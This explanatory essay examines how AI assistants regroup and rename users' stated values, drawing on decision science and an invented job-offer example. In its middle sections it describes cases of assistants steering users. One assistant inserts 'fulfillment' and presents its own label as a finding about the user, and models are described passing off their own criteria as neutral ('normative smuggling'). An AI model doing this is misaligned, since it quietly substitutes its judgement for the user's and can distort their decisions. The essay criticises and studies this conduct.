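# How AI assistants merge and split the categories people use for their own values

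## What it means to merge or split someone's values

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude often change the categories in which people describe their own values. A person describes what matters to them in their own words, and the assistant replies with a summary, plan or comparison that uses fewer, more or different headings. Usually nobody asked for the change. The change can help because a long list is hard to think with, and a good heading can help a person see that three separate worries are really one. But it can also replace the person's own way of dividing up their life with somebody else's, and a decision based on the new headings may then come out differently.

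A *value category* is a heading under which a person groups things that matter to them, such as "family" or "not owing anyone". *Merging* replaces two or more value categories with one, and *splitting* replaces one with two or more. *Renaming* changes the words of a heading but not the number of categories. Because people use a heading's words to decide what belongs under it, renaming can also add things to a category or exclude things that used to be in it.

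Sometimes the new headings come from a *value framework*, a set of value categories written before the person has said anything. One example is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of nineteen basic values. *GROW* (2026) describes an AI coach for goals and well-being that uses a much smaller framework, with four areas of life: work or studies, relationships, personal growth or health, and leisure. The coach asks what matters to the user in each area, then asks for a score from 1 to 7 for how closely the user's actions match. Someone who cares most about staying out of debt has to fit that under one of the four areas.

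People who prefer a few broad categories are called "lumpers" and people who prefer many narrow ones "splitters", terms that come from natural history. In *Whence Lumpers and Splitters?*, Glenn Branch of the National Center for Science Education traced the pairing to the naturalist Edward Newman in 1845, though it is usually credited to Charles Darwin's letter to J. D. Hooker of 1 August 1857. Lumpers and splitters could differ widely in their counts. Hewett Watson wrote to Darwin on 13 August 1855 that Hooker, a lumper, would reduce the vascular plants to 60,000 species or fewer, while the French botanist Alexis Jordan would raise them to 300,000.

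### Where it happens

An assistant can merge or split someone's values during ordinary tasks, such as summarising a journal. *YAQIN* (2026) describes a support app for Muslim women in the UK with a reflection journal that automatically sorts entries under themes such as "faith" and "family", so that the writer can find them later. An entry about praying beside one's mother could belong under either. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* describes an optional end-of-year feature that picks out high-level themes from a user's 2025 conversations. If someone lists nine values and asks for "my top three", the assistant has to merge some or drop some.

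In a table that compares options for a personal decision, such as a pros-and-cons table, the rows are value categories, even if nobody calls them that. *CritLens* (2026) presents a tool for decisions based on reviews. The paper criticizes earlier systems in which a language model writes the decision criteria, because they implicitly assume that the model's criteria are good enough to use directly. The tool treats those criteria as a first draft, and the user looks for gaps and removes any criteria the model made up.

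An assistant's memory is the store of notes about a user that it carries from one conversation to the next. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data, and found that users had explicitly asked for only 4% of them. Even slight rewording in an entry can lose something. One user asked for cheap meal suggestions that would give more energy through the day. The entry, as the paper quotes it, records a wish to improve energy levels by adjusting diet. It leaves out "cheap", so a reader couldn't tell that price mattered to the user, though it may have been the main point.

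OpenAI has since changed the form of these notes. Its *Dreaming* announced a background process that draws on many chats and keeps a single summary up to date, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile under categories such as work, hobbies and travel. If a person's first concern is an ageing parent, that concern has no obvious place under those three. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary is a high-level view and may omit details. Claude's memory is instead a list of short files by topic, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (2026) explains how users can read, edit or delete each one. In both products, the headings remain after the conversations that produced them, and the assistant may base later advice on them.

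An assistant merges or splits someone's values most directly when they ask it for advice. For Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and classed roughly 6% of those as requests for personal guidance. They sorted these requests into nine domains, including relationships, parenting, career and finance, and 26% concerned work and careers. When a conversation touched several domains, they filed it under the most prominent one. This merging is reasonable for counting conversations, but it would be a poor way to help the person asking, because their difficulty may be that the question belongs to several domains at once.

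Even without a table or summary, an assistant can change how someone's values are categorized. *Model vs. User* (2026), a study of whose values prevail in long conversations, includes a sample exchange in which the user has a stable job and a chance to do something "much more independently", with less predictable income. The assistant's first reply sets "stability and security" against "autonomy and fulfillment". Stability and autonomy are fair paraphrases, but nothing in the user's message mentions fulfillment. In the next turn, the user puts the word in quotation marks, objects that it is hard to quantify against a guaranteed paycheck, and offers other words, among them "bored", "stagnant" and "something I'm proud of". Later, the assistant tells the user that they sound "genuinely" unfulfilled, presenting its own label as a finding about them. One exchange can't show how common this is,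 but it does show that a single word added in a reply can be enough.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A person has an offer of a better-paid job in another city and can't decide. They ask an assistant for help and list what matters to them:

- looking after Mum
- the kids
- the Sunday table
- my trade
- not owing anyone

The assistant replies that their priorities seem to be "Family, Career, Financial security", and offers to compare the two choices on that basis.

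That reply does three things that most people would let pass. It merges the first three headings into "Family". It renames "my trade" as "Career" and "not owing anyone" as "Financial security". It also implies a ranking, because people tend to read a short list of priorities as running from most to least important. The assistant may only have kept the order in which the person mentioned things, but the person never said that the list was a ranking.

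The merge is the easiest to see and perhaps the easiest to defend. Mum and the kids are family by any definition. The Sunday table is less clearly family, since it may include neighbours and old workmates who aren't relatives, and the person might miss the habit more than the company.

Renaming a "trade" as a "career" changes its meaning. A trade is something a person does, with its own skills and standards, while a career is a course through a series of jobs. A promotion can advance someone's career while taking them away from the work of their trade. "Not owing anyone" also means something different from "financial security", and there is experimental evidence that people treat them differently. In *The Opportunity Cost of Debt Aversion*, Martínez-Marquina and Shi (2024) assigned debts to participants at random. One-third of the participants passed up high returns to concentrate on repaying.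 On average, participants treated a dollar less of debt as worth $1.03 of savings, although the two are equal on a balance sheet. The gap is small, and a debt assigned in an experiment is a poor substitute for owing money to a relative. But if some people will give up returns to be clear of a debt, a heading that covers only how well off they are will omit something they care about.

### Weights and the additive model

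To say how much a change of headings matters, it helps to have numbers. A *weight* is a number for how much a category counts in a decision, and the weights of all the categories add up to 1. Suppose that, after long thought, the person in the example would give these:

| Value category | Weight |
|---|---|
| looking after Mum | 0.10 |
| the kids | 0.10 |
| the Sunday table | 0.10 |
| my trade | 0.40 |
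| not owing anyone | 0.30 |

The numbers are an assumption that gives later calculations a fixed starting point. Real people rarely have such figures in mind, and a good deal of research suggests that they partly construct their preferences when asked about them.

Decision analysts combine weights with scores in what they call an additive model. Each option gets a score on each category, and the value of the option is the sum of each weight times the matching score:

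$$V(a) = w_1 s_1(a) + w_2 s_2(a) + \dots + w_n s_n(a)$$

Here $a$ is an option, $w_i$ is the weight of category $i$, and $s_i(a)$ is how well the option does in that category. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a guide for civil servants, gives the best option on each criterion a score of 100, the worst a score of 0, and the rest scores in between. In its worked example, one option scores 100, 75, 75 and 100 on four criteria with weights of 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. Its total is 25 + 37.5 + 7.5 + 15 = 85, which ranks it first of four options.

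In the guide's method, a weight has to reflect how much the difference between the worst option and the best one matters, not just how important the category is. In its example, safety is very important in a family car, but if all the cars on the shortlist are about equally safe, safety can't help anyone choose between them and should get a low weight. The usual procedure is to give 100 to the category where the swing from worst to best matters most, then rate the others against it. In the invented example, the person might put "my trade" at 100, "not owing anyone" at 75, and each of the other three at 25. Those ratings add up to 250, and dividing each by 250 gives the weights in the table. A weight of 0.10 for the kids could therefore mean that they would do nearly as well in either city, even if this person cares a great deal about them.

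The model also assumes that the categories are separate. If the Sunday table matters mainly because Mum comes to it, the sum counts part of the same good twice.

With only two options, the better option in each category scores 100 and the other scores 0. Suppose staying is better for Mum, the kids and the Sunday table, and also for the trade, because the new post is mostly supervision. Suppose too that the new post's higher pay would clear what the person owes.

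| Value category | Weight | Take the job | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| looking after Mum | 0.10 | 0 | 100 |
| the kids | 0.10 | 0 | 100 |
| the Sunday table | 0.10 | 0 | 100 |
| my trade | 0.40 | 0 | 100 |
| not owing anyone | 0.30 | 100 | 0 |
| **Total value** | | **30** | **70** |

Now put the assistant's three headings in place of the five, and let each inherit the weight of whatever it replaced.

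| Value category | Weight | Take the job | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.30 | 0 | 100 |
| Career | 0.40 | 100 | 0 |
| Financial security | 0.30 | 100 | 0 |
| **Total value** | | **70** | **30** |

The recommendation reversed entirely because "my trade" was renamed. A supervisor's post is a step up in a career, so that row now favours taking the post, with a weight of 0.40 that the person had given to something else. Merging the three family headings had no effect, because all three favoured staying and adding them together left the totals unchanged.

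The other renaming does no harm here because better pay serves both "not owing anyone" and "financial security", but it would matter if the move required a loan, which would mean owing someone.

Two assumptions behind this result favor the assistant. The first is that "Family" inherits a weight of exactly 0.30. Someone who weighs the three new headings from scratch may well choose a different figure, since people tend to give a value more total weight when it appears as several categories than when it appears as one, which researchers call splitting bias. The second is that nobody treats the order of the headings as a ranking. If the person or the assistant assumes "Family" is the heaviest heading because it comes first, and gives it 0.60, staying wins again by 60 points to 40. The person's own weights supported that choice, but here it would result from two mistakes that happened to cancel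 out.

An assistant could avoid this by repeating the five headings word for word, and sometimes it should, but the person asked for help because their own list hadn't helped them decide. They might see "Family" and recognise that Mum, the kids and the Sunday table, which they had listed separately, are one thing to them, the life they would be leaving. They might see "Career" and realise that ambition had been part of "my trade" all along. Or they might accept both words because they sound sensible, and make the decision on terms they would not have chosen. The assistant's reply would be the same in every case. What determines whether such a change clarifies a person's values or imposes someone else's?

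## How to tell clarifying from imposing

When a person already has values that bear on a decision, new headings clarify those values if they match them and impose if they don't. *Clarifying Values*, a review of methods that help patients make health decisions, similarly defines clarifying as sorting out what matters to someone in a given decision. But decades of psychological research suggest that for many decisions, people don't yet have values to sort.

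### How people construct preferences

In *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter first published in 1980, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein wrote that people who study values take it as an article of faith that respondents have reasonably well-defined opinions, which careful questioning can bring out even if the respondents have never put them into words or numbers. On this view, *value elicitation* (any procedure for getting a person to state what they value and how much) is a neutral tool.

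The three psychologists argued that when people don't know what they want, the procedure used to question them can shape the values they express. It can confuse them, which adds random error, or hint at a "correct" answer, which pushes everyone the same way. It can also make their views look more extreme than they are by suggesting a clarity that isn't there. The labels "Family, Career, Financial security" might have this last effect even if each label were accurate, because they make a muddled list look settled.

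Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) argue instead, in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* ("labile" means easily changed), that nobody can know what they want in all possible situations, so people build specific preferences from more basic values, using cues from a world that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. Fischhoff (2005), in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, made this one of four parts of any evaluation: a person has to settle what the question is, understand its terms, work out a value for that question from their basic values, and express it. For example, someone may have believed for decades that they should look after their mother, but that belief alone doesn't settle whether doing so outweighs a better-paid job in another city, a question they may never have faced.

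Much of the evidence for constructed preferences comes from experiments in which people answer two versions of what should be the same question and contradict themselves. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed the best-known case, the *preference reversal*, in which someone chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one such study on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with chips worth 25 cents each. A typical pair of bets looked like this:

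| | Likely bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 11/12 chance of 12 chips | 2/12 chance of 79 chips |
| Lose | 1/12 chance of 24 chips | 10/12 chance of 5 chips |

On average, the two bets pay exactly the same:

$$\text{likely bet: } \frac{11 \times 12 - 1 \times 24}{12} = 9 \text{ chips} \qquad \text{long shot: } \frac{2 \times 79 - 10 \times 5}{12} = 9 \text{ chips}$$

Each participant first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. About half chose the likely bet, but 87% of that group put a higher price on the long shot, as did about 88% of all participants.

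The usual explanation is that people focus on different things when they answer the two questions. When they set a price, they seem to start from the amount they could win, here 79 chips, and adjust it down by too little. When they choose, they focus more on the chance of winning. In a later experiment, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed nearly two-thirds of reversals to people overpricing the long shot. The rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes weren't money, such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two. This drop would be expected if asking for a price makes people focus on monetary prizes.

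These contradictions can cost people money. Suppose someone values the long shot at 14 chips and the likely bet at 8, but prefers the likely bet. An experimenter sells them the long shot for 14, swaps it for the likely bet, and buys that back for 8. The person has lost 6 chips without playing either bet. Some participants kept to their answers even though this let an experimenter take their money repeatedly.

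The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit these results with experiments designed around thirteen possible objections, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in markets where people faced the same choices repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. A person deciding whether to move away from their mother has none of those aids and may decide only once.

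Slovic also reviewed an experiment that is closer to what assistants do. People considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by those numbers, only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. People seem to give the most important consideration more weight when they choose than when they balance one thing against another. So an assistant could leave someone with different priorities depending on whether it asks "which matters more, your mum or the money?" or "what pay rise would make up for seeing her less?"

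Slovic concluded that when people face important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, including those about jobs and careers, they construct their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list".

### If there is no master list, can anyone impose one?

Someone could use this research to argue that an assistant can't impose values at all:

1. People form their values, at least partly, while answering questions about them.
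2. So before the questions, there was no list that a summary could get right or wrong.
3. To impose categories on someone is to replace a list they already had.
4. Therefore an assistant that regroups someone's values imposes nothing.

The first premise is about half true. It holds for many specific trade-offs, but people can also have a good deal settled before they are asked. In a 1979 experiment by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, one group judged how many times as serious a death from each of 34 causes was as a loss to society of $1 million, and another group used a loss of $10,000. If people had held dollar values for these deaths, the second group's multiples should have been a hundred times larger, but they were almost identical. An alcohol-related death was rated 0.91 times as serious as the standard loss in the first group and 0.89 times in the second, which implies values of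 about $910,000 and $8,900. Yet the two groups agreed closely about which deaths were worse, with a correlation of 0.94 across the 34 causes. They seem to have already had an ordering and made up the dollar values. These group averages can't show how firm any one person's ordering was, but they do show that a single answer can be partly reported and partly invented.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) places people's answers on a scale according to how much they reveal about what the person cares about. The paper is about people whose ratings developers use to train language models, but the scale applies more widely. Non-attitudes, which are answers people give only because someone asked, are at one end. Constructed preferences carry some information about what a person cares about, and genuine preferences carry the most. Genuine preferences tend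 to stay the same over time and when the question is reworded, predict what the person does, and fit with their related attitudes. If someone has refused for twenty years to borrow money, even from a brother who offered, then "not owing anyone" was one of their values long before an assistant asked about it.

The second premise wrongly treats having no complete list as having no list. In the invented example, the person had typed five headings before the assistant replied, so the assistant could get them wrong even if the person had thought of them only a minute earlier. Using new words that mean roughly the same doesn't excuse the assistant, because people's stated priorities depend on the wording. In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, researchers labelled the same life values either broadly, as in "benevolence", or with examples, as in "helpful,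 honest, forgiving". In all three experiments, people's measured priorities agreed less well when the labels changed.

The argument fails because its third premise is wrong. It is possible to impose something on a person who had no list already, and someone with no settled view is easier to lead than someone with a firm one. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean on patients choosing a treatment. If patients form their preferences while a doctor informs them and frames the options, the doctor is helping to construct those preferences, whether or not anyone intends it. MacLean thought this made the doctor's job harder and riskier, and that doctors should help construct preferences consciously and without dominating the patient. If he is right, the research on constructed preferences gives assistants more reason to be careful, because their choice of headings may help determine what the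 person comes to want.

The argument does show that faithfulness to a hidden, complete list can't be the standard. Any standard has to depend partly on how the person and the assistant arrived at the new headings.

### Building values carefully

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, faced the same problem with surveys that ask people what they would pay for something like a cleaner lake. They thought such surveys made unrealistic demands on respondents, who mostly have no price in mind. But they still thought some answers were better than others. They wanted survey designers to act "as architects, working to build a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists uncovering something buried.

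Gregory and colleagues had no true price to compare results against, so they proposed judging a method by its process. They thought a good method should allow for several dimensions of value, keep refusals to answer rare, exclude irrelevant factors, separate facts from values, and use the right question. They also wanted the list of what matters to come from the people affected, whereas the usual survey took it from experts.

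Some of this suits personal decisions well. An assistant may know more than the user about rents in the new city or the tax on a pay rise, but the user is the authority on what the Sunday table is worth. Excluding irrelevant considerations is more dangerous. In the damage claims Gregory and colleagues considered, the law made some considerations irrelevant, such as who was to blame for a spill. No law does that for a decision about moving house, so an assistant that drops the Sunday table as minor makes part of the decision for the user.

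*Poorly Thought-Out Values* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2019) argues that nobody can elicit people's values on unfamiliar issues without influencing them. To learn what someone really feels, there may be no substitute for a back-and-forth procedure in which the person asking acknowledges that they are helping to create the values. An assistant could acknowledge this simply by writing "I've grouped your five points into three" instead of "your priorities are". The paper also warns that basic inconsistencies may remain even after great care.

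Even a careful process won't always lead to one right set of headings. Slovic accepted that quite different justifications for a choice could be equally legitimate if people had arrived at them thoughtfully. So the most we can hope for is a standard that rules out bad groupings and lets the person choose among the rest.

### What can go wrong

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defines the term by three conditions. First, a person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, their surroundings offer an explicit version of a value, usually a simplified or quantified one. Third, that version comes to dominate their reasoning without their having adapted it.

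His main example is the *US News & World Report* ranking of American law schools. Before the ranking existed, applicants read about each school's mission, talked to people and visited, and many worked out what they wanted from a legal education by doing so. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that, once the rankings appeared, most applicants simply wanted the "best" school and used the ranking to decide which school that was.

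Nguyen thinks value capture leaves people with values that fit them poorly, even when they accept it willingly. When he took up rock climbing, he adopted the standard goal of moving up the difficulty grades and was miserable. He then changed the goal to climbing elegant routes with control, and flourished. He argues that people improve their values by living with them and adjusting them, and that someone who takes a value exactly as supplied skips that step. He doesn't object to values that come from outside the person. A friend taught him to hear what was good in jazz, and he went on to develop his own taste. He also doesn't object to a simple target, such as a daily step count, if the person checks now and then that it still serves what they really want.

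Nguyen's argument about value capture depends heavily on institutions deliberately making their measures rigid so that officials can compare and add them up. Nobody can get *US News* to change its formula for them, but a user can tell an assistant "trade, not career" and get a new table at once. A single summary in a chat is therefore a weak case of value capture. Stronger cases are a fixed framework, such as the four areas of life used by the GROW coach, and a heading that stays in an assistant's memory for months. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen lists being near "a technology" among the ways value capture can start.

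He also describes a less visible form, *application capture*, in which a person still describes their values the same way but applies them using somebody else's criteria. The person with the job offer might still say that their trade matters most to them. But if they compare the two jobs using a table with a row for "Career", they will judge the jobs by career rather than by their trade.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) looks more directly at language models. *Ambiguity collapse* happens when a model settles on one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the thinking and arguing people normally use to work out what they mean. One result is the loss of *residuals*. Strictly, a residual is something a person said that fits none of the categories offered, but the paper also includes things that sit between categories. The Sunday table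 could go in either category, and once it is under "Family", a reader can't tell there was any doubt. Researchers who sort interview material by hand sometimes put awkward passages under a temporary "miscellaneous" heading and return to them later, and an assistant could do the same.

Another result is what they call *normative smuggling*, in which a model replaces the user's reasons with its own criteria and presents the outcome as neutral. Their example is a manager who asks a model which candidate is the most "qualified". The word could mean productive, good with the team or able to lead, but the model names one candidate as though there were one correct answer. The word "career" can have the same effect because it implies that moving up is better than staying put, which the person with the trade never said.

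Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful, and they object only when harm follows. Their paper is a taxonomy illustrated with other people's research, so we can't tell from it how often harm follows.

The principles developers publish for their models can't settle the matter alone, because models have to interpret those too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment by He and colleagues, who gave rules written by Anthropic to a panel of judge models. The judges often disagreed about the same scenario, and on what counts as "humanity's benefit" they disagreed in 85% of scenarios. A rule telling an assistant to respect each user's own values would have the same problem, since two models could both accept it and still disagree about whether using the category "Family" respects what this person said.

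*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of disempowerment in Claude conversations, places the harm in the person's value judgement, which it calls inauthentic when it isn't true to their own values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. They have the facts right, but while talking to an assistant they come under pressure, without noticing, to accept that economic needs should override the environment, or the reverse. The paper uses "values" to mean lasting principles, and holds that people must discover these for themselves.

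This works best for what Fischhoff would call basic values. It is harder to apply to a trade-off the person has never considered, because they have no view yet for the judgement to match. Nguyen had similar trouble when he first tried to explain value capture as a violation of autonomy. He gave that version up because even the most independent people get many of their values from others. He now asks mainly whether a value fits the person's life and whether they have been free to adjust it. Those seem better questions to ask about an assistant's headings, since the words nearly always come from outside the person.

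### When a person lacks the word

A person can also be harmed by not having a word for their experience. The philosopher Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, as Fürst recounts, discusses Carmita Wood, who was sexually harassed before that concept existed. Wood left her job because of a professor's behaviour. When she claimed unemployment insurance, she could only say that she had quit for "personal reasons", and officials turned her down. The missing concept also made it harder for her to understand what had happened to her. Someone later suggested the term "sexual harassment" while activists were planning a public meeting about such behaviour.

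An assistant that only repeated Wood's own phrase back to her would have been faithful to it but wouldn't have helped her, so a good standard can't simply forbid new words. But in *New Words for Old Wrongs* (2018), the philosopher Ishani Maitra argues that labels such as "sexual harassment" and "statutory rape" both let people see an experience as a new instance of a wrong they already recognise and distort how they understand it. A person who needs a new word may therefore also need to check what else it implies.

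### Four questions

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any new set of headings. The questions combine several authors' concerns, but none of the works above proposes them as a test.

1. Can someone trace each new category to the person's own words?
2. Do the new categories keep the distinctions the person would act on?
3. Does the person still endorse them after seeing another grouping?
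4. If the decision changes, can the person say why?

Each new heading should trace back to something the person said, and each thing they said should trace forward to a heading or to a note that it didn't fit. All three headings in "Family, Career, Financial security" trace back to something the person said, but "Fulfillment", which the assistant introduced in the *Model vs. User* exchange, doesn't. Tracing only shows where a heading came from, though. "Career" plainly came from "my trade", and using it still reversed the recommendation.

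Asking about distinctions reveals that mistake, because the person would choose differently depending on which of the two words they used. Any useful grouping loses some distinctions, so the standard is whether the person would act on the ones it loses. Merging Mum, the kids and the Sunday table did no harm while both options affected them in the same way. Suppose the employer then offers a post with weekdays away and weekends at home. That would protect the Sunday table but leave Mum with nobody to take her to the doctor on a Tuesday, so the same merge now hides a difference that matters to the decision.

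Showing people a second grouping is useful because "yes, that's right" is weak evidence when they have seen only one. Nguyen cites research on cognitive fluency, the ease with which people take something in, which finds that they are more inclined to believe what is easy to process, and a tidy set of three headings is very easy to process. The assistant could also offer "the life I'd be leaving, the work itself, and being clear of what I owe" and ask which grouping is closer. If the person still keeps "Family", their agreement is stronger evidence. If they simply prefer whichever version they saw last, they learn little from either, and it would be better to go back to the original five.

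A person can consistently agree with a category and still mean something different by it than the assistant does. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and asking each of them twice won't reveal the difference. Similarly, a person might endorse "Family" every time and mean everyone at the Sunday table, while the assistant means relatives. Asking the person what belongs under the heading would reveal the mismatch.

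The last question matters most when the new headings have changed what someone plans to do. "I'd forgotten how much I used to want my own crew" is a reason, because it is about the person's life and they can check it against what they remember. "It scores higher on Career" only repeats the table. This test can fail because, according to Slovic, people constructing a preference can add new considerations that bolster one option, so they may come up with a reason after making the choice it is meant to explain. But a person who can give no reason for a reversal has good grounds to suspect the headings.

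Losing a distinction that the person would act on is the most serious failure of the four, because it can change the decision without anyone noticing. A heading that nobody can trace to the person's words is less serious, provided the person has had a real chance to reject it.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the user says "just give me three". They have asked for a merge, and an assistant that replies with a lecture on the richness of human values would be ignoring what they want. In the job example, three is easy:

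- the life here (Mum, the kids, the Sunday table)
- my trade
- not owing anyone

This version has the same number of headings as the assistant's first attempt, and it passes the tests for tracing and distinctions, at least for the two original options. The words in brackets add one line and let the person undo the merge later. If they use the three headings as a shorthand and return to the longer list when something doesn't fit, they are doing what Nguyen recommends with step counts.

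The request is harder to meet if someone lists nine things that have little in common, because the assistant has to leave some out or invent headings so broad that they exclude nothing, such as "well-being". Leaving some out requires judging which matter most, which the user hasn't done. "Just three" could also mean either the three most important or a short version of all nine, so the assistant can ask which. If the user won't say, it can pick three, state that the choice is its own, and name the six it left out. Naming them is worthwhile even if it annoys the user, because someone who sees only three headings may not notice that the one they cared about is missing.

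In the other case, the assistant suggests that "my trade" and "not owing anyone" are both about independence, and the delighted user replies that they have been trying to say so for years. "Independence" appears nowhere in their message, so it fails a strict reading of the tracing question. Carmita Wood's case shows why rejecting it would be a mistake. The user can do the tracing afterwards. If they can go back over their own list and say how the word explains it, for instance that they hate being in debt for the same reason they hate having a foreman over them, the word has helped them understand something they already cared about.

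The person's relief isn't enough to show that a word fits what they meant, since a clear word may feel right simply because it is clear. The assistant also needs to check whether the word blurs distinctions the person makes. "Independence" could also cover living far from one's family, so an assistant that adopted it as a heading might start to count the move away from Mum as a point in favour of the job, which the person almost certainly didn't mean. The assistant could offer another word, such as "pride", and ask whether moving away would make them more independent in the sense they care about. If they say no, they can keep "independence" and note what it leaves out.

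## Drawing out a person's values in conversation

An assistant can group only the values a person has told it about, and most people list those in a message typed in a minute or two. The five headings in the invented example came from such a message. A list like this can be wrong before anyone merges or splits it, because the person may leave out things that matter to them and the conversation may change how much each thing seems to matter.

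### What people leave out

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested whether people can list their objectives, the things they want from a decision, when they know the decision well. In the first study, MBA students imagined choosing a business school again and wrote down every objective relevant to them. They then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of 28 possible ones, such as "geographic location" and "availability of electives". Finally, they matched the ticked objectives to the ones they had written. A ticked objective with no match was one they had left out.

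On average, students ticked 13.6 objectives but had thought of only 6.0 of those themselves. Most students (71%) had missed at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first.

Students who rank objectives straight after matching them might favour the ones they had thought of, or overrate the others because there were so many. In a second study, with executive MBA students, the researchers therefore waited about a week before asking for the ranking. This time 35% had left out their most important objective. For a third study, they recruited students who were choosing a summer internship, gave them a week to think about their objectives, and sent a reminder after about three days, but these students did no better.

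| Decision | Students analysed | Objectives ticked | Thought of unaided | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The internship students also rated the importance of each objective from 1 to 9. The objectives they had left out averaged 6.8, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had thought of.

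Two findings suggest that these results don't just reflect students being lazy at the start or ticking anything that sounds sensible. If laziness were the explanation, the students who wrote the shortest lists should have found the most to add later, but there was no such pattern in the first study. The researchers also slipped a made-up objective about mentoring other employees into the internship ratings, and students gave it only 2.9.

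That check doesn't show whether a student who ticked "personal growth potential", for example, had forgotten that objective or adopted it on the spot. People readily construct preferences when asked, so students probably adopted some of the objectives on the spot. The design is also biased in the other direction, because students were generous in matching their own items to the master list. One counted "an enjoyable environment" as the same objective as making good networking contacts. Stricter matching would have made their own lists look even less complete.

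Bond and colleagues also describe interviews that Keeney held in the mid-1990s with twelve executives of the new company Seagate Software. He spoke to each for about an hour, prompting them with questions about customers, shareholders and their own careers, and then sent each their list to correct. Together the executives named 39 specific objectives, but on average each had named only 14, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. When they saw the combined list, they agreed that it was what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence about personal values, because agreeing to a colleague's objective for a company is easier than discovering one of your own. But it shows that an hour of skilled questioning can still miss many objectives.

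None of this research tested whether people with incomplete lists make worse decisions, as the 2008 paper acknowledges. The additive model shows how they could. A value category that nobody mentions has a weight of zero. In the invented example, staying wins by 70 points to 30. Suppose the person has forgotten that they've always wanted to live by the sea, and the new city is on the coast. If that concern has a weight of $w$, the other five share what remains, and the totals become:

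$$\text{take the job: } 30(1-w) + 100w \qquad \text{stay: } 70(1-w)$$

The two are equal when $w$ is about 0.29. A single forgotten concern would need nearly as much weight as "not owing anyone" to reverse the result. But two forgotten concerns with weights of 0.15 each would also reverse it if both favoured the job, and people in these studies typically forgot seven or eight.

### How a supplied category can help

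In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked students why they had just overlooked many of their own objectives for choosing a poster. About half of those who gave a usable explanation described thinking too narrowly, for example by getting stuck on a few aspects. Another 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough.

The researchers also sorted each master list from the 2008 data into four groups of similar objectives. In the first set they analysed, students had thought of 2.60 objectives in the group they covered best, compared with the 1.84 predicted if forgetting were spread evenly. In the group they covered worst, they had thought of 0.58, compared with a predicted 1.36. Some, perhaps much, of that gap would appear even if people forgot at random, because the researchers ranked each student's groups by how many objectives the student had produced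 in them. Still, the idea that forgetting is concentrated in certain groups fits older research on memory, which found that people recall more items from a list when they hear the names of the items' categories. For example, someone thinking about pay and job titles may not think of their health until somebody mentions it.

Three experiments tested ways to help people list more of their objectives. In the first, 20 doctoral students listed what they wanted from a dissertation topic and came up with about seven objectives each. They then saw headings such as "personal objectives while a student" and "professional objectives after graduating", and added 4.5 more on average. They rated the additions almost as important as the originals, 7.3 against 7.7 on a nine-point scale. But the students also had a second chance to think, so either that or the headings could have helped.

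In the second experiment, 158 MBA students had only one chance to list their objectives for choosing a business school. One group wrote on blank lines, another under five headings, and a third below four sample objectives. The group with headings listed more objectives than the group with blank lines, 12.7 against 9.2. But when they read the master list, both groups found they had missed the same number, 7.9. The headings seem to have led students to break down objectives they had already thought of rather than think of new ones. The students who saw examples missed the most, 10.8. Showing people part of a list can make the rest harder to recall, and here it may have kept students thinking about objectives like the four examples, three of which concerned reputation or ranking.

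In the third experiment, 295 MBA students listed their objectives for an internship and then received one of six requests to add to the list. Five of the requests began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones matter just as much, and that most people can find more with a little thought.

| Second request | Objectives added, on average | Students who added any |
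|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning, then add any, under four headings | 3.56 | 81.4% |

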